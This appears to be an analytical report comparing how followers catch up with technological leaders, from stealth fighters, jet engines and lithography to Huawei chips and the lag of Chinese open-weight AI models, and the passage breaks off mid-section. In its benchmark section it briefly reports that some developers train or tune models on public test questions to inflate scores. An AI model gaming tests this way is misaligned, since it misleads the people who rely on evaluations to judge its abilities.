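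The Gillis also argue that China saved little money. They put the cost of a J-20 at $100–120 million and of an F-22 at $143 million. They call this a saving of 14 to 20%, though their figures give 16 to 30%. The comparison is weak evidence about copying because the $143 million leaves out development, where a copier should save most. The Los Angeles Times' *China stealth jet is no reason to boost U.S. defense spending* (2011) gives at least $355 million for each F-22, roughly the whole programme's cost divided by the number of aircraft. Nobody outside China knows what the J-20 cost to develop.

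In 2017, six years after F-22 production had stopped, the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion before the first new aircraft was built. That was a quarter of the price of the 194 aircraft in the plan. The Gillis take this as evidence that copying is expensive even for the inventor. But $10 billion is less than half of what the United States had spent developing the F-22, so the know-how it had kept was still worth a great deal.

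### Was Germany a fair comparison?

The Gillis criticise Michael Horowitz, among other scholars, for writing that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy. In his theory, reorganising an armed force to use them is often harder. *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019) contains his and Shahryar Pasandideh's response to the article, along with the Gillis' reply. The Gillis told Gady that the objection they met most often, mainly from political scientists, was that a sufficiently determined country will find a way. They answer that some skills take decades of practice, however much a government wants them.

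Germany started closer to its rival's level than China did. By 1906 Germany made more steel than Britain, and Krupp was one of the best armour makers in the world. In the late 1990s China's only experience of building combat aircraft was with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of China's longer delay must come from this weaker start, but two cases are too few to show how much came from that and how much from the complexity of stealth.

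It also helps to compare how long each copy took with how long the original took:

| Original and copy | Stage compared | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought and Nassau | Construction | 14 months | 27 months |
| B-29 and Tu-4 | Order to first flight | 25 months | 23 months |
| F-22 and J-20 | Start of project to service | About 20 years | About 20 years |

Copying saved little or no time in any of these cases, although the German figure looks worse than it should because Britain built the Dreadnought unusually fast, partly by using guns ordered for other ships. Imitation may therefore never have saved much time on major weapons. The clearest change is that a new fighter now takes two decades to develop, so a follower that must repeat most of the work ends up many more years behind.

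The choice of the F-22 also matters, because it was among the most complex weapons in the world and China already had a much better record with missiles. Erickson made that judgement about missiles in *China's Massive Military Parade Shows Beijing is a Missile Superpower* (2019), published in the same year as the Gillis' article. In 2014, testimony to a US congressional commission, USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, had also named missiles as an exception to China's weakness in applied research.

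### What counts as catching up

The length of the American lead in stealth fighters depends heavily on the milestone:

| Milestone | United States | China | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of a prototype | 1990 | 2011 | 20 years |
| Entry into service | 2005 | 2017 | 12 years |
| First flight of the fighter with its intended engines | 1997 | 2023 (reported) | About 26 years |

China has done better on numbers, building more J-20 stealth fighters than the 187 F-22s the United States built for service. It had about 300 J-20s by mid-2025 and was making nearly 120 a year, according to Particle's *RUSI Projects China Could Field About 1,000 J-20 Stealth Fighters by 2030*, which summarises work by the British think tank RUSI. At that rate, it would have about 960 by the end of 2030. However, the United States and its allies had already received more than 1,000 F-35s by 2025.

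Performance is the most important measure and the hardest to judge. No J-20 has fought an F-22, and photographs do not show how good an aircraft's sensors or software are. The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was at least ahead of every country except the United States. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that being second may be worth little when aircraft must evade radar, because a small defect can give them away. That is a fair point about a fight with an F-22, but it matters less against Taiwan or India, which have no stealth fighters, or if the J-20's job is to shoot down the tanker aircraft that American fighters depend on.

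### Countering a weapon instead of copying it

China can counter American weapons instead of matching them, as the Soviet Union did with American carriers. An anti-ship missile costs between about $200,000 and a little over $1 million, while the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford cost more than $13 billion. Serbia shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft with a missile system that the Soviet Union had designed around 1960.

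Countering stealth reliably is much harder than that one success suggests. *Chinese Perceptions of Stealth*, a study from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, describes Chinese writers' high hopes for low-frequency radar and other new sensors. Its author, Ecklebe, said in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) that these sensors are either unproven or have serious limits, such as poor accuracy. Ecklebe still considered China's air defences formidable, because they combine data from many radars and missiles in one network.

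Mauro Gilli accepted that counters are often far cheaper, but pointed out to Gady that the United States can use the same approach. Its B-1 bomber, for example, forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences. He also asked why China was building carriers, fighters and submarines if missiles were enough. Missiles can keep an enemy away from China's coast, but China probably wants ships and aircraft because it needs them to operate farther away. A cheap counter can therefore protect a follower from a leader's weapon without giving the follower the same power over other countries.

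### Why jet engines are so hard

Engines are the best evidence for the Gillis' argument. A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, whose spinning blades drive the compressor. Hotter gas gives more thrust from an engine of the same size. In modern fighters the gas enters the turbine at more than 1,600°C, although the nickel alloy in the blades melts at around 1,350°C.

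Manufacturers keep the blades from melting mainly by cooling them. Air from the compressor flows through narrow channels inside each blade and out of tiny holes, forming a cooler film over the surface. A ceramic coating a fraction of a millimetre thick keeps out more of the heat. If the coating flakes off or dust blocks the holes, the blade can soon fail.

The blades also have to resist being pulled apart as they spin. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperatures it slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. The American company Pratt & Whitney solved this by casting each blade as a single crystal, and its first such blades entered airline service in 1982.

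To make a single-crystal turbine blade, workers pour molten alloy into a ceramic mould in a vacuum furnace and slowly lower the mould out of the heat, so that the metal solidifies from the bottom up. Many crystals start to form, but a narrow spiral passage lets only one grow into the blade. A ceramic core inside the mould forms the cooling channels, and workers dissolve it afterwards. If the mould moves at the wrong speed or the core shifts slightly, the blade is unusable.

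As Soviet engineers found with the Nene, examining a finished blade does not reveal the furnace settings used to make it. Service life is even harder to copy because a fault may appear only after hundreds of hours of running. Engineers then have to find the cause, change the process and run the engine again. Early Chinese engines in the J-11, China's version of the Su-27, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for the Su-27's own engines.

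China and India have both spent decades on fighter engines:

| Engine | Work began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WS-9, China (licensed Rolls-Royce Spey) | 1975 | Approval of an all-Chinese version in 2003 |
| WS-10, China | 1987 | Regular use in the J-11 from about 2010 |
| WS-15, China | 1990s | Two reportedly powered a J-20 in flight in 2023 |
| Kaveri, India | 1989 | India dropped it from its Tejas fighter in 2008 |

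The WS-9 engine took 28 years to develop, even though Rolls-Royce had sold China the licence. By the Gillis' figures, China spent about $22 billion developing combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, yet a WS-15 engine exploded on the ground in 2015. Three of the four J-20 fighters performing at an air show in November 2018 had gone back to Russian engines.

China has since progressed faster than the Gillis' account suggested. In 2021 it displayed J-20s with WS-10 engines, and new J-20s no longer rely on Russian engines. China has also put the WS-10 in the single-engine J-10C, which suggests that its air force now trusts the engine, because an engine failure in a single-engine fighter usually means losing the aircraft. The WS-15's status is less certain, and RUSI still listed engines among the open questions about the J-20 in early 2026. Airliner engines, which have to run for many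 thousands of hours, remain a weakness. China's C919 airliner uses engines from a French-American company, and the American government briefly suspended their export in 2025.

India's Kaveri jet engine produced about 70 kilonewtons of thrust instead of the 81 it needed, and was more than 100 kg too heavy. The Tejas fighter flies with an American engine, the F404, and late engine deliveries have held up production of the newest Tejas. India's defence laboratories had made single-crystal blades for a helicopter engine by 2021. In August 2025 the government announced that it would develop a much more powerful fighter engine with the French company Safran.

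India spent less than $500 million on the Kaveri in its first two decades, a small fraction of what China spent on engines in five years. The comparison suggests that money matters a great deal, though even China's very large spending did not produce quick results.

### Which predictions have held up since 2019

The Gillis said that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time or cost, not that it would fail. China's engine programme has been slow and expensive, which supports their claim. They were also right that stealth spreads slowly. The American B-2 first flew in 1989, and no other country has put a stealth bomber into service.

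They were too pessimistic about China's fighters without stealth, where they wrote that China was struggling to catch up even with Russia. A year after their article, Bronk's *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends* included the forecast that China would become the leading non-Western source of combat aircraft from the mid-2020s. In 2020 China had 90 to 100 J-16s, an advanced fighter descended from the Su-27. RUSI put the number at about 450 by the end of 2025.

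In 2019 the Gillis also wrote that the J-15, a Chinese carrier fighter, was so underpowered that it had to take off with half its fuel or half its missiles. In 2025 China showed an improved J-15 and a new stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from the carrier Fujian using the ship's catapults.

Bronk (2026) writes in *The evolution of Russian and Chinese air power threats* that by 2025 Chinese air power posed a fundamentally different level of threat to American dominance than it had in 2020. China began flying two tailless "sixth-generation" aircraft in December 2024. FlightGlobal reports that the Pentagon thinks they are at an early stage and could enter service by 2035. The United States chose Boeing to build its own sixth-generation aircraft, the F-47, in March 2025 and expected it to fly in 2028. But the United States had secretly flown experimental aircraft for the programme years earlier,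 so China's flights do not prove that China is ahead.

The United States is now trying to catch up with China in some types of missile. It began developing a new air-to-air missile, the AIM-260, in 2017, largely because of China's long-range PL-15. In May 2025 Pakistani J-10Cs firing PL-15s shot down at least one Indian fighter, a French-built Rafale, according to American and French officials. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* attributes the success to a network that passed radar data to the fighters and missiles. The Gillis had thought China was least likely to have caught up in combining sensor data. This was a single battle, and India had reportedly underestimated the missile's range, so it is limited evidence of how China would do against American aircraft.

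The Gillis' record on drones is mixed. When China exhibited a mock-up of the CH-7 stealth drone, some commentators concluded that China had overtaken the United States. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, answered that a mock-up was far from an operational aircraft. The CH-7 first flew in December 2025, seven years later. China has moved faster with other designs, and its September 2025 parade included uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones (QOSHE, *China's AI Arsenal*, 2026). Chinese experts have doubts about how well such systems would work in a war, and CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* lists their concerns about sensors, testing and communications.

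Mauro Gilli also told Gady in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away." Drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine. The Strategist's *Big Chinese drones, European fighters* recounts how Ukraine used cheap ones in June 2025 to damage or destroy tens of Russian aircraft. The Gillis had been writing mainly about large, reusable drones, which did prove vulnerable once Russia organised its air defences, but they had not expected small ones to matter so much. Horowitz, who discusses this kind of warfare in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, calls the use of large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons "precise mass". Many of these drones use motors, cameras and batteries from the consumer industry, which China dominates, so civilian factories are much more useful for making them than for making stealth fighters.

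## Why do some state efforts to catch up succeed and others stall?

The Chinese factories that supply batteries for cheap drones grew partly because the Chinese government spent heavily on electric cars. Its spending on advanced chips has bought much less. Other governments have had equally mixed results in civilian industries:

| Effort | Began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, mechanised industry | 1868 | Manufactures rose from about a quarter of exports in 1883 to about 60% in 1896 |
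| Brazil, personal computers | 1977 | Three to five years behind throughout the 1980s |
| South Korea, memory chips | 1983 | Level with the leaders in about nine years |
| China, electric cars | 2001 | More than 70% of world production in 2024 |
| China, advanced chips | 1990s | About five years behind in 2026, without the machines for the next step |

### Translating the Industrial Revolution into Japanese

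Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that Japan industrialised before any other non-Western country largely because its government paid translators to put technical books into Japanese. They searched the catalogues of thousands of libraries and found that English, French, German and Italian accounted for 84% of the world's technical books in 1870. There were 71 in Arabic and almost none in Japanese.

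Japanese at first lacked words for things like the telegraph, and translators had to agree on new ones. A government institute published a small English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one with many technical terms followed in 1871. Translators built the new words from Chinese characters that educated Japanese already knew. "Telegraph", for example, became *denshin*, or "electric message". Japan had translated only 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900. At least 74% of the translators whom Juhász and colleagues could identify worked for the government. Private translators had little reason to take on the work, because anyone could paraphrase a translation and sell it.

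To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues estimated how useful British inventions were to each industry. They compared the words in the industry's technical manuals with those in British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals closely matched the patents, but charcoal manuals did not. They then looked at which industries grew fastest between 1880 and 1910 in 37 countries and regions.

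Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure increased their exports 12 percentage points a year faster and their productivity 1.2 points faster. This pattern appeared only from about 1890, after the books had appeared. The effect was smaller in regions that spoke one of the four well-supplied languages, and on average there was no effect in other regions.

Japan's other reforms are a less likely explanation because the government had carried out most of them by 1875, eight years before the export boom began. The measure also doesn't depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate, so it does not simply reflect demand from industries already growing. But it compares industries with each other, so it cannot show how much of the whole boom the books caused. Japanese mills also bought British machines and founded schools to teach workers how to run them.

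### How Samsung caught up in memory chips

Samsung decided in 1983 to make DRAM, the main type of computer memory. It bought a chip design from Micron, an American company short of cash, and manufacturing technology from Sharp of Japan. It also hired Korean engineers who had worked for American chipmakers. By the end of the year it had a working 64-kilobit chip, about four years after the first American and Japanese ones. Its lag shrank to about two years for the next generation, one year for the generation after that and six months for the 4-megabit chip in 1988. In 1992 it was among the first to develop a 64-megabit chip, and it became the world's largest DRAM maker.

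The South Korean government provided cheap credit and paid more than half the cost of a joint research project on the 4-megabit chip. Samsung's other businesses covered its chip losses when memory prices collapsed in 1985. Samsung was also lucky that the slump drove Intel and other American companies out of DRAM, and that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan pushed prices back up just as Samsung increased production.

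### China's batteries and electric cars

China tried for decades to catch up in petrol cars by requiring foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese ones. Volkswagen signed the first large agreement in 1984. In 2020 Chinese brands still had less than 40% of the Chinese car market. By 2024 they had about 65%, mainly because of electric and hybrid cars.

China's government began funding research on electric cars in 2001 and subsidising buyers in 2009. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated total government support from 2009 to 2023 at about $231 billion. From 2015 to 2019, carmakers in practice had to use batteries from an approved list of Chinese suppliers to qualify for subsidies. This kept out Korean and Japanese companies, which made better batteries at the time.

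Chinese companies also bet on a battery chemistry that others had neglected. Researchers at the University of Texas had invented the lithium iron phosphate battery in the 1990s. It stores less energy per kilogram than rival types but is cheaper and safer. The patent holders let Chinese companies make it without paying royalties if they sold it only in China. Those companies improved it until it was good enough for ordinary cars, and by 2024 nearly half of the world's electric-car batteries were of this type.

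### Brazil's protected computers

Brazil excluded foreign companies from its market for small computers in 1977, hoping to become technologically independent. Brazilian companies reverse engineered American machines, mainly Apple and IBM models. *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1993) uses newspaper prices for 513 Brazilian models from 1984 to 1992 to estimate how much buyers paid for features such as memory and disk space. It then compares the prices of equivalent machines in Brazil and the United States.

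A similar computer cost 70 to 100% more in Brazil than abroad. Brazilian computers improved quickly, but American ones improved faster. In 1985 Brazilian buyers got about the value for money that Americans had got in mid-1981. By 1990 the lag had grown to more than five years. Luzio and Greenstein (1995, published version) put the cost to buyers at nearly 20% of their spending on computers.

Much of the problem came from suppliers. Computer makers had to use Brazilian components, which cost two to five times the world price. When President Collor promised in 1990 to end the protection, the surviving companies cut prices sharply and the lag shrank to about four years. Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, credits the policy with building local technical skills and limiting the power of multinational companies for more than a decade. However, many of the engineers lost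 their jobs or became sales representatives once foreign companies returned.

### What an extreme-ultraviolet machine does

Chipmakers print a chip's circuits by shining patterned light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and then etching the pattern into the surface. They repeat this for dozens of layers. The process is called lithography, and the finest detail it can print is given by:

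smallest detail = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the chemicals and the pattern. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre (nm) light and focus it through water (immersion), which gives an aperture of 1.35. Standard extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and have an aperture of 0.33. Dividing wavelength by aperture gives 143 nm for DUV and 41 nm for EUV, so with the same k an EUV machine prints details about 3.5 times finer.

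EUV light is hard to make and use. Inside the machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. One pulse flattens each droplet and the next turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% of the light at each reflection, so only about 2% is left after eleven reflections.

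Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Each has more than 100,000 parts, and some of the most important come from companies with no real competitor. The German company Zeiss polishes the mirrors so finely that, if a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. A country that copied ASML's design would therefore also have to reproduce decades of work by ASML's suppliers.

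A country trying to match ASML would also need demanding customers. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, helped to pay for ASML's research and tested its early machines. Even with their help, 13 years passed between ASML's first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) prototypes in 2006 and the mass production of chips with its EUV machines in 2019. Nikon and Canon of Japan, which had once led the world in lithography, also worked on EUV but gave up, even though no embargo kept them from Western suppliers.

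### How far China's chipmakers have got

China launched large state chip projects in the 1990s. SMIC, now its leading chipmaker, dates from 2000, and its main lithography company from 2002. A national investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $100 billion in all. Local subsidies and companies' own spending added to that. Some of the money was wasted. A project to build a chip factory in Wuhan, with a budget of nearly $20 billion, had collapsed by 2021 without producing a chip. The $100 billion is also less impressive than it sounds, since TSMC alone invested about $30 billion in 2024.

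Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It generated the right light but had not made a working chip. That was still true in August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype of the light source alone. The company said that 90% of the parts were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away, according to InternetUA's *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності* (2026). If China took as long as ASML to go from prototype to production, it would be making EUV chips in about 2038. It should be quicker, because it knows that the method works and which designs succeeded.

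China has moved faster in DUV lithography than some expected. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that Chinese immersion machines would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A month later, ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing them, about two decades after ASML did. The forecast for commercial scale may still be roughly right, because James puts Chinese output at five machines a year and ASML's at 130.

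SMIC therefore makes its best chips with imported DUV machines, using extra steps to get finer patterns than the machines can print directly. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. They inferred that SMIC had printed guide lines 128 nm apart, then used repeated coating and etching to produce four times as many lines, 32 nm apart. N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6 process, which entered production about five years earlier. Huawei's chip is much less efficient than current chips, partly because of Huawei's own designs. Apple's low-power core does 20% more work using 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does using 4.5 watts.

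Every extra step also raises costs and can introduce defects, which lower the yield, or the share of chips that work. SMIC does not publish its yields, but news reports in early 2025 put the yield for Huawei's AI chips at about 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. In a simple model, yield is e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²). With 0.2 defects per cm², 26% of 6.65 cm² pieces of silicon would work, compared with 45% of 4 cm² pieces. Those are about the sizes of the main pieces in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 AI chips, respectively. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, thinks Huawei shrank them to improve its yield.

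Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that Nvidia, the American market leader, will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Huawei's output would match the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, while Nvidia's would match 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese-made stacks, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

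Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The capability gap will grow in the meantime because Nvidia is improving quickly. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is about 7 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2026 and will be about 17.5 times as powerful in 2027.

### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

The AI data centre that Huawei built in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, November 2026).

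Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips and a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three showed signs of use, such as moving fans and water vapour. They estimated from Huawei's sales when each building opened that the site was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 12% of Colossus 2.

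A single site does not show China's total computing capacity, and Horinger may not be the largest. In *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, James (2026) reported in July that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai had finished a site that uses only Chinese chips and has more than three times Horinger's power capacity, and had switched on part of it. China is not short of buildings or electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimated the power capacity of China's data centres of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than the one in chip production.

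### Do export controls slow China or spur it?

The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole.

Huawei's own phone chips are good evidence that the controls slowed it down. In 2020, Huawei and Apple were among the first customers for N5, TSMC's 5 nm process. Five years later, despite intense effort and state support, Huawei had not returned to that level. Its best phone chip used SMIC's N+3 process, which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* describes as significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

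Supporters of the controls add that relaxing them would quickly undo their effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese suppliers the customers they had lacked. Chinese chipmakers used to prefer foreign equipment, so Chinese toolmakers had few chances to find and fix faults in their tools. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes the result for SMIC as a captive market, with its factories running at 93.7% of capacity. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible even if the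 United States relaxes its controls.

SMIC's record revenue is weak evidence of technical progress, because a company can also increase its revenue by raising prices during a shortage. There is a shortage now, and Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. China set up its national chip fund five years before the controls on Huawei began, so it would have tried to replace foreign suppliers anyway. The new DUV machines are better evidence for the critics, since Chinese factories would have had less reason to try them if they could buy any machine they wanted from ASML.

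Both sides can be right about different years. The controls have left China with fewer and worse chips in the 2020s, but have probably brought forward the date when it can make its own chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls restrict chips only as a means of limiting China's computing power for AI. If so, the controls are worthwhile only if the next few years of AI development matter more than the 2030s.

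### What separates the successes from the failures

Five conditions seem to matter, but none of them fits every case:

| Case | Pace of the technology | Tools and parts | Competition | Written knowledge | Stage to skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese textiles | Slow | Available from Britain | Foreign | Plentiful once translated | None |
| Korean memory | Fast | Available from abroad | Foreign | Partial | None |
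| Chinese electric cars | Fast | Mostly available | Mainly Chinese at first | Partial | Petrol engines |
| Brazilian computers | Fast | Costly and mostly local | Brazilian, plus smugglers | Plentiful | None |
| Chinese advanced chips | Fast | Best ones barred | Limited by controls | Partial | None so far |

Followers catch up more easily when a technology changes slowly. The Soviet Union, for example, copied bombers much more successfully than computers. Samsung still caught up in memory chips, which were improving very quickly, because each new generation required new equipment and Samsung could buy the same machines as its Japanese rivals. Rapid progress is a much bigger obstacle for followers that cannot buy the latest tools.

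Buying the tools is not enough to catch up. Until 2020 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could get almost any equipment except EUV machines, yet it began producing 14 nm chips only in late 2019, about four years after TSMC introduced its equivalent. China took even longer to master a jet engine it had licensed.

Export customers put useful pressure on Samsung, because an American computer maker could easily switch to another supplier. Brazilian computer makers did not export, and the large companies and government offices that bought their machines had no legal alternative. But Chinese companies sold almost all their electric cars at home until about 2020, so exports cannot be essential to catching up. These companies had to compete with dozens of other Chinese carmakers, and from 2020 with Tesla's factory in Shanghai. Brazil also had at least ten sizeable computer makers, but even the best could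 not match world prices while paying several times the world price for components.

Written knowledge helps most when the lack of it is the main obstacle, as it was in Japan. Brazil had plenty of written knowledge. IBM published a detailed technical manual for its personal computer, and Brazilian engineers copied the machine successfully, but that did not make their components any cheaper. Samsung got much of what it needed from experienced engineers rather than from documents.

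A new technology can let a follower skip the stage at which the leader is strongest. Electric cars made a century of experience with petrol engines much less valuable, and established carmakers were slow to switch because they still earned their profits from those engines. Huawei hopes to do something similar in chips by stacking layers of circuits, which would reduce its need for finer printing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first stacked AI chip in 2030. Nvidia plans to do the same about two years earlier and with much finer printing, so stacking may not help Huawei catch up.

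## How far behind are the followers in AI, and how do they keep up?

Huawei's AI chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, but the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones. Most leading American models are closed, so customers can use them over the internet but cannot download them. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai mostly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Estimates of the lag between the two groups range from about one month to about ten, mainly because researchers test different abilities and count from different dates.

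### Counting back to an equal score

The simplest method takes an open-weight model's score and counts back to the day when a closed model first matched it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with a score of 368. The best Chinese and American open-weight models were these:

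| Open-weight model | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 323 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 175 days | 177 days |

Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days, so the lag grew by 29 days. An estimate of the lag therefore depends on whether someone calculates it just before or just after a release.

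Moonshot took slightly less than 64 days. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), dates the release of Moonshot's model to October, before the weights came out. Moonshot therefore matched Fable 5.1 in one to two months.

The lag shows no clear trend across earlier open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

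The estimate of Kimi K3's lag depends heavily on which American model it is compared with. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Moonshot said K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that Fable 5 had come out only 37 days before K3, but doubts that the headline scores prove parity. Raschka, using an independent index, counts 95 days from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. That is more than twice the lag implied by Moonshot's claim, although 11 of the 95 days were the wait between K3's release and the release of its weights.

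### Harder tests show longer lags

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the leading models on the index since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. In a separate comparison by country, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The country average is longer partly because it includes the early years, when some of the best open-weight models were American.

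The increase from three months to four is too small to show that the gap is widening, because each model's score on the index is uncertain by several points in either direction. In April 2026, for example, Kimi K2.6's score was somewhere between 148 and 159 and GPT-5.5's between 155 and 166, while the average gap between open and closed models was only 8 points.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models for Epoch AI and estimated a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a Claude model from June, so the gap had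 stayed roughly the same.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a security capability Anthropic had first announced in Claude Mythos Preview appeared in GLM-5.3 within about five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its competitors, but its estimate agrees with that of the British institute, which has no such interest.

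The longest estimates of the lag come from private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks set target scores on each one, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model reached each target. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. On both, the lag had been shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

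The most likely reason for the difference is that some developers train their models on public test questions, or adjust the models until they do well on those tests. But private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty installation there can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private mathematics tests, which could have helped a closed model reach a target early.

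Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that each benchmark suits only the models of a particular era, so one fixed set of benchmarks cannot measure the gap over several years. Once most models answer nearly every question on an old test correctly, that test can no longer show which model is best.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its main index with a version that has more private questions and more real software and research tasks. Qi Ruifeng (2026), writing on the Chinese news site iFeng, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came 12th on the new version, with 47 points to Fable 5.2's 65. It had ranked fourth on the old one. Kimi's score is 28% below Fable 5.2's on the new version but only 8% below it on the index Raschka used.

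The longer estimates are probably the better guide to whether a lead could become decisive, because difficult work such as AI research matters more for that than answering exam questions. Even a few months' lag can mean a large gap in capability. By scaling01's figures, the length of software task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months, so a model four months behind could manage tasks half as long, and one eight months behind a quarter as long.

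### Models the public has not seen

All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and developers finish models before they release them. Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If so:

true lag = measured lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its own back

If the leader kept Fable 5.1 for 60 days before releasing it and Moonshot kept Kimi for 15, the true lag would be 138 days rather than the measured 93. Nobody outside the companies knows the real delays. The leader can usually wait longer, because a follower's model soon looks out of date.

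Developers sometimes delay a public release deliberately. Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations that defend software, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. Comparisons of publicly available models leave out such a model until its developer or a rival releases an equivalent.

### How close the leaders are to each other

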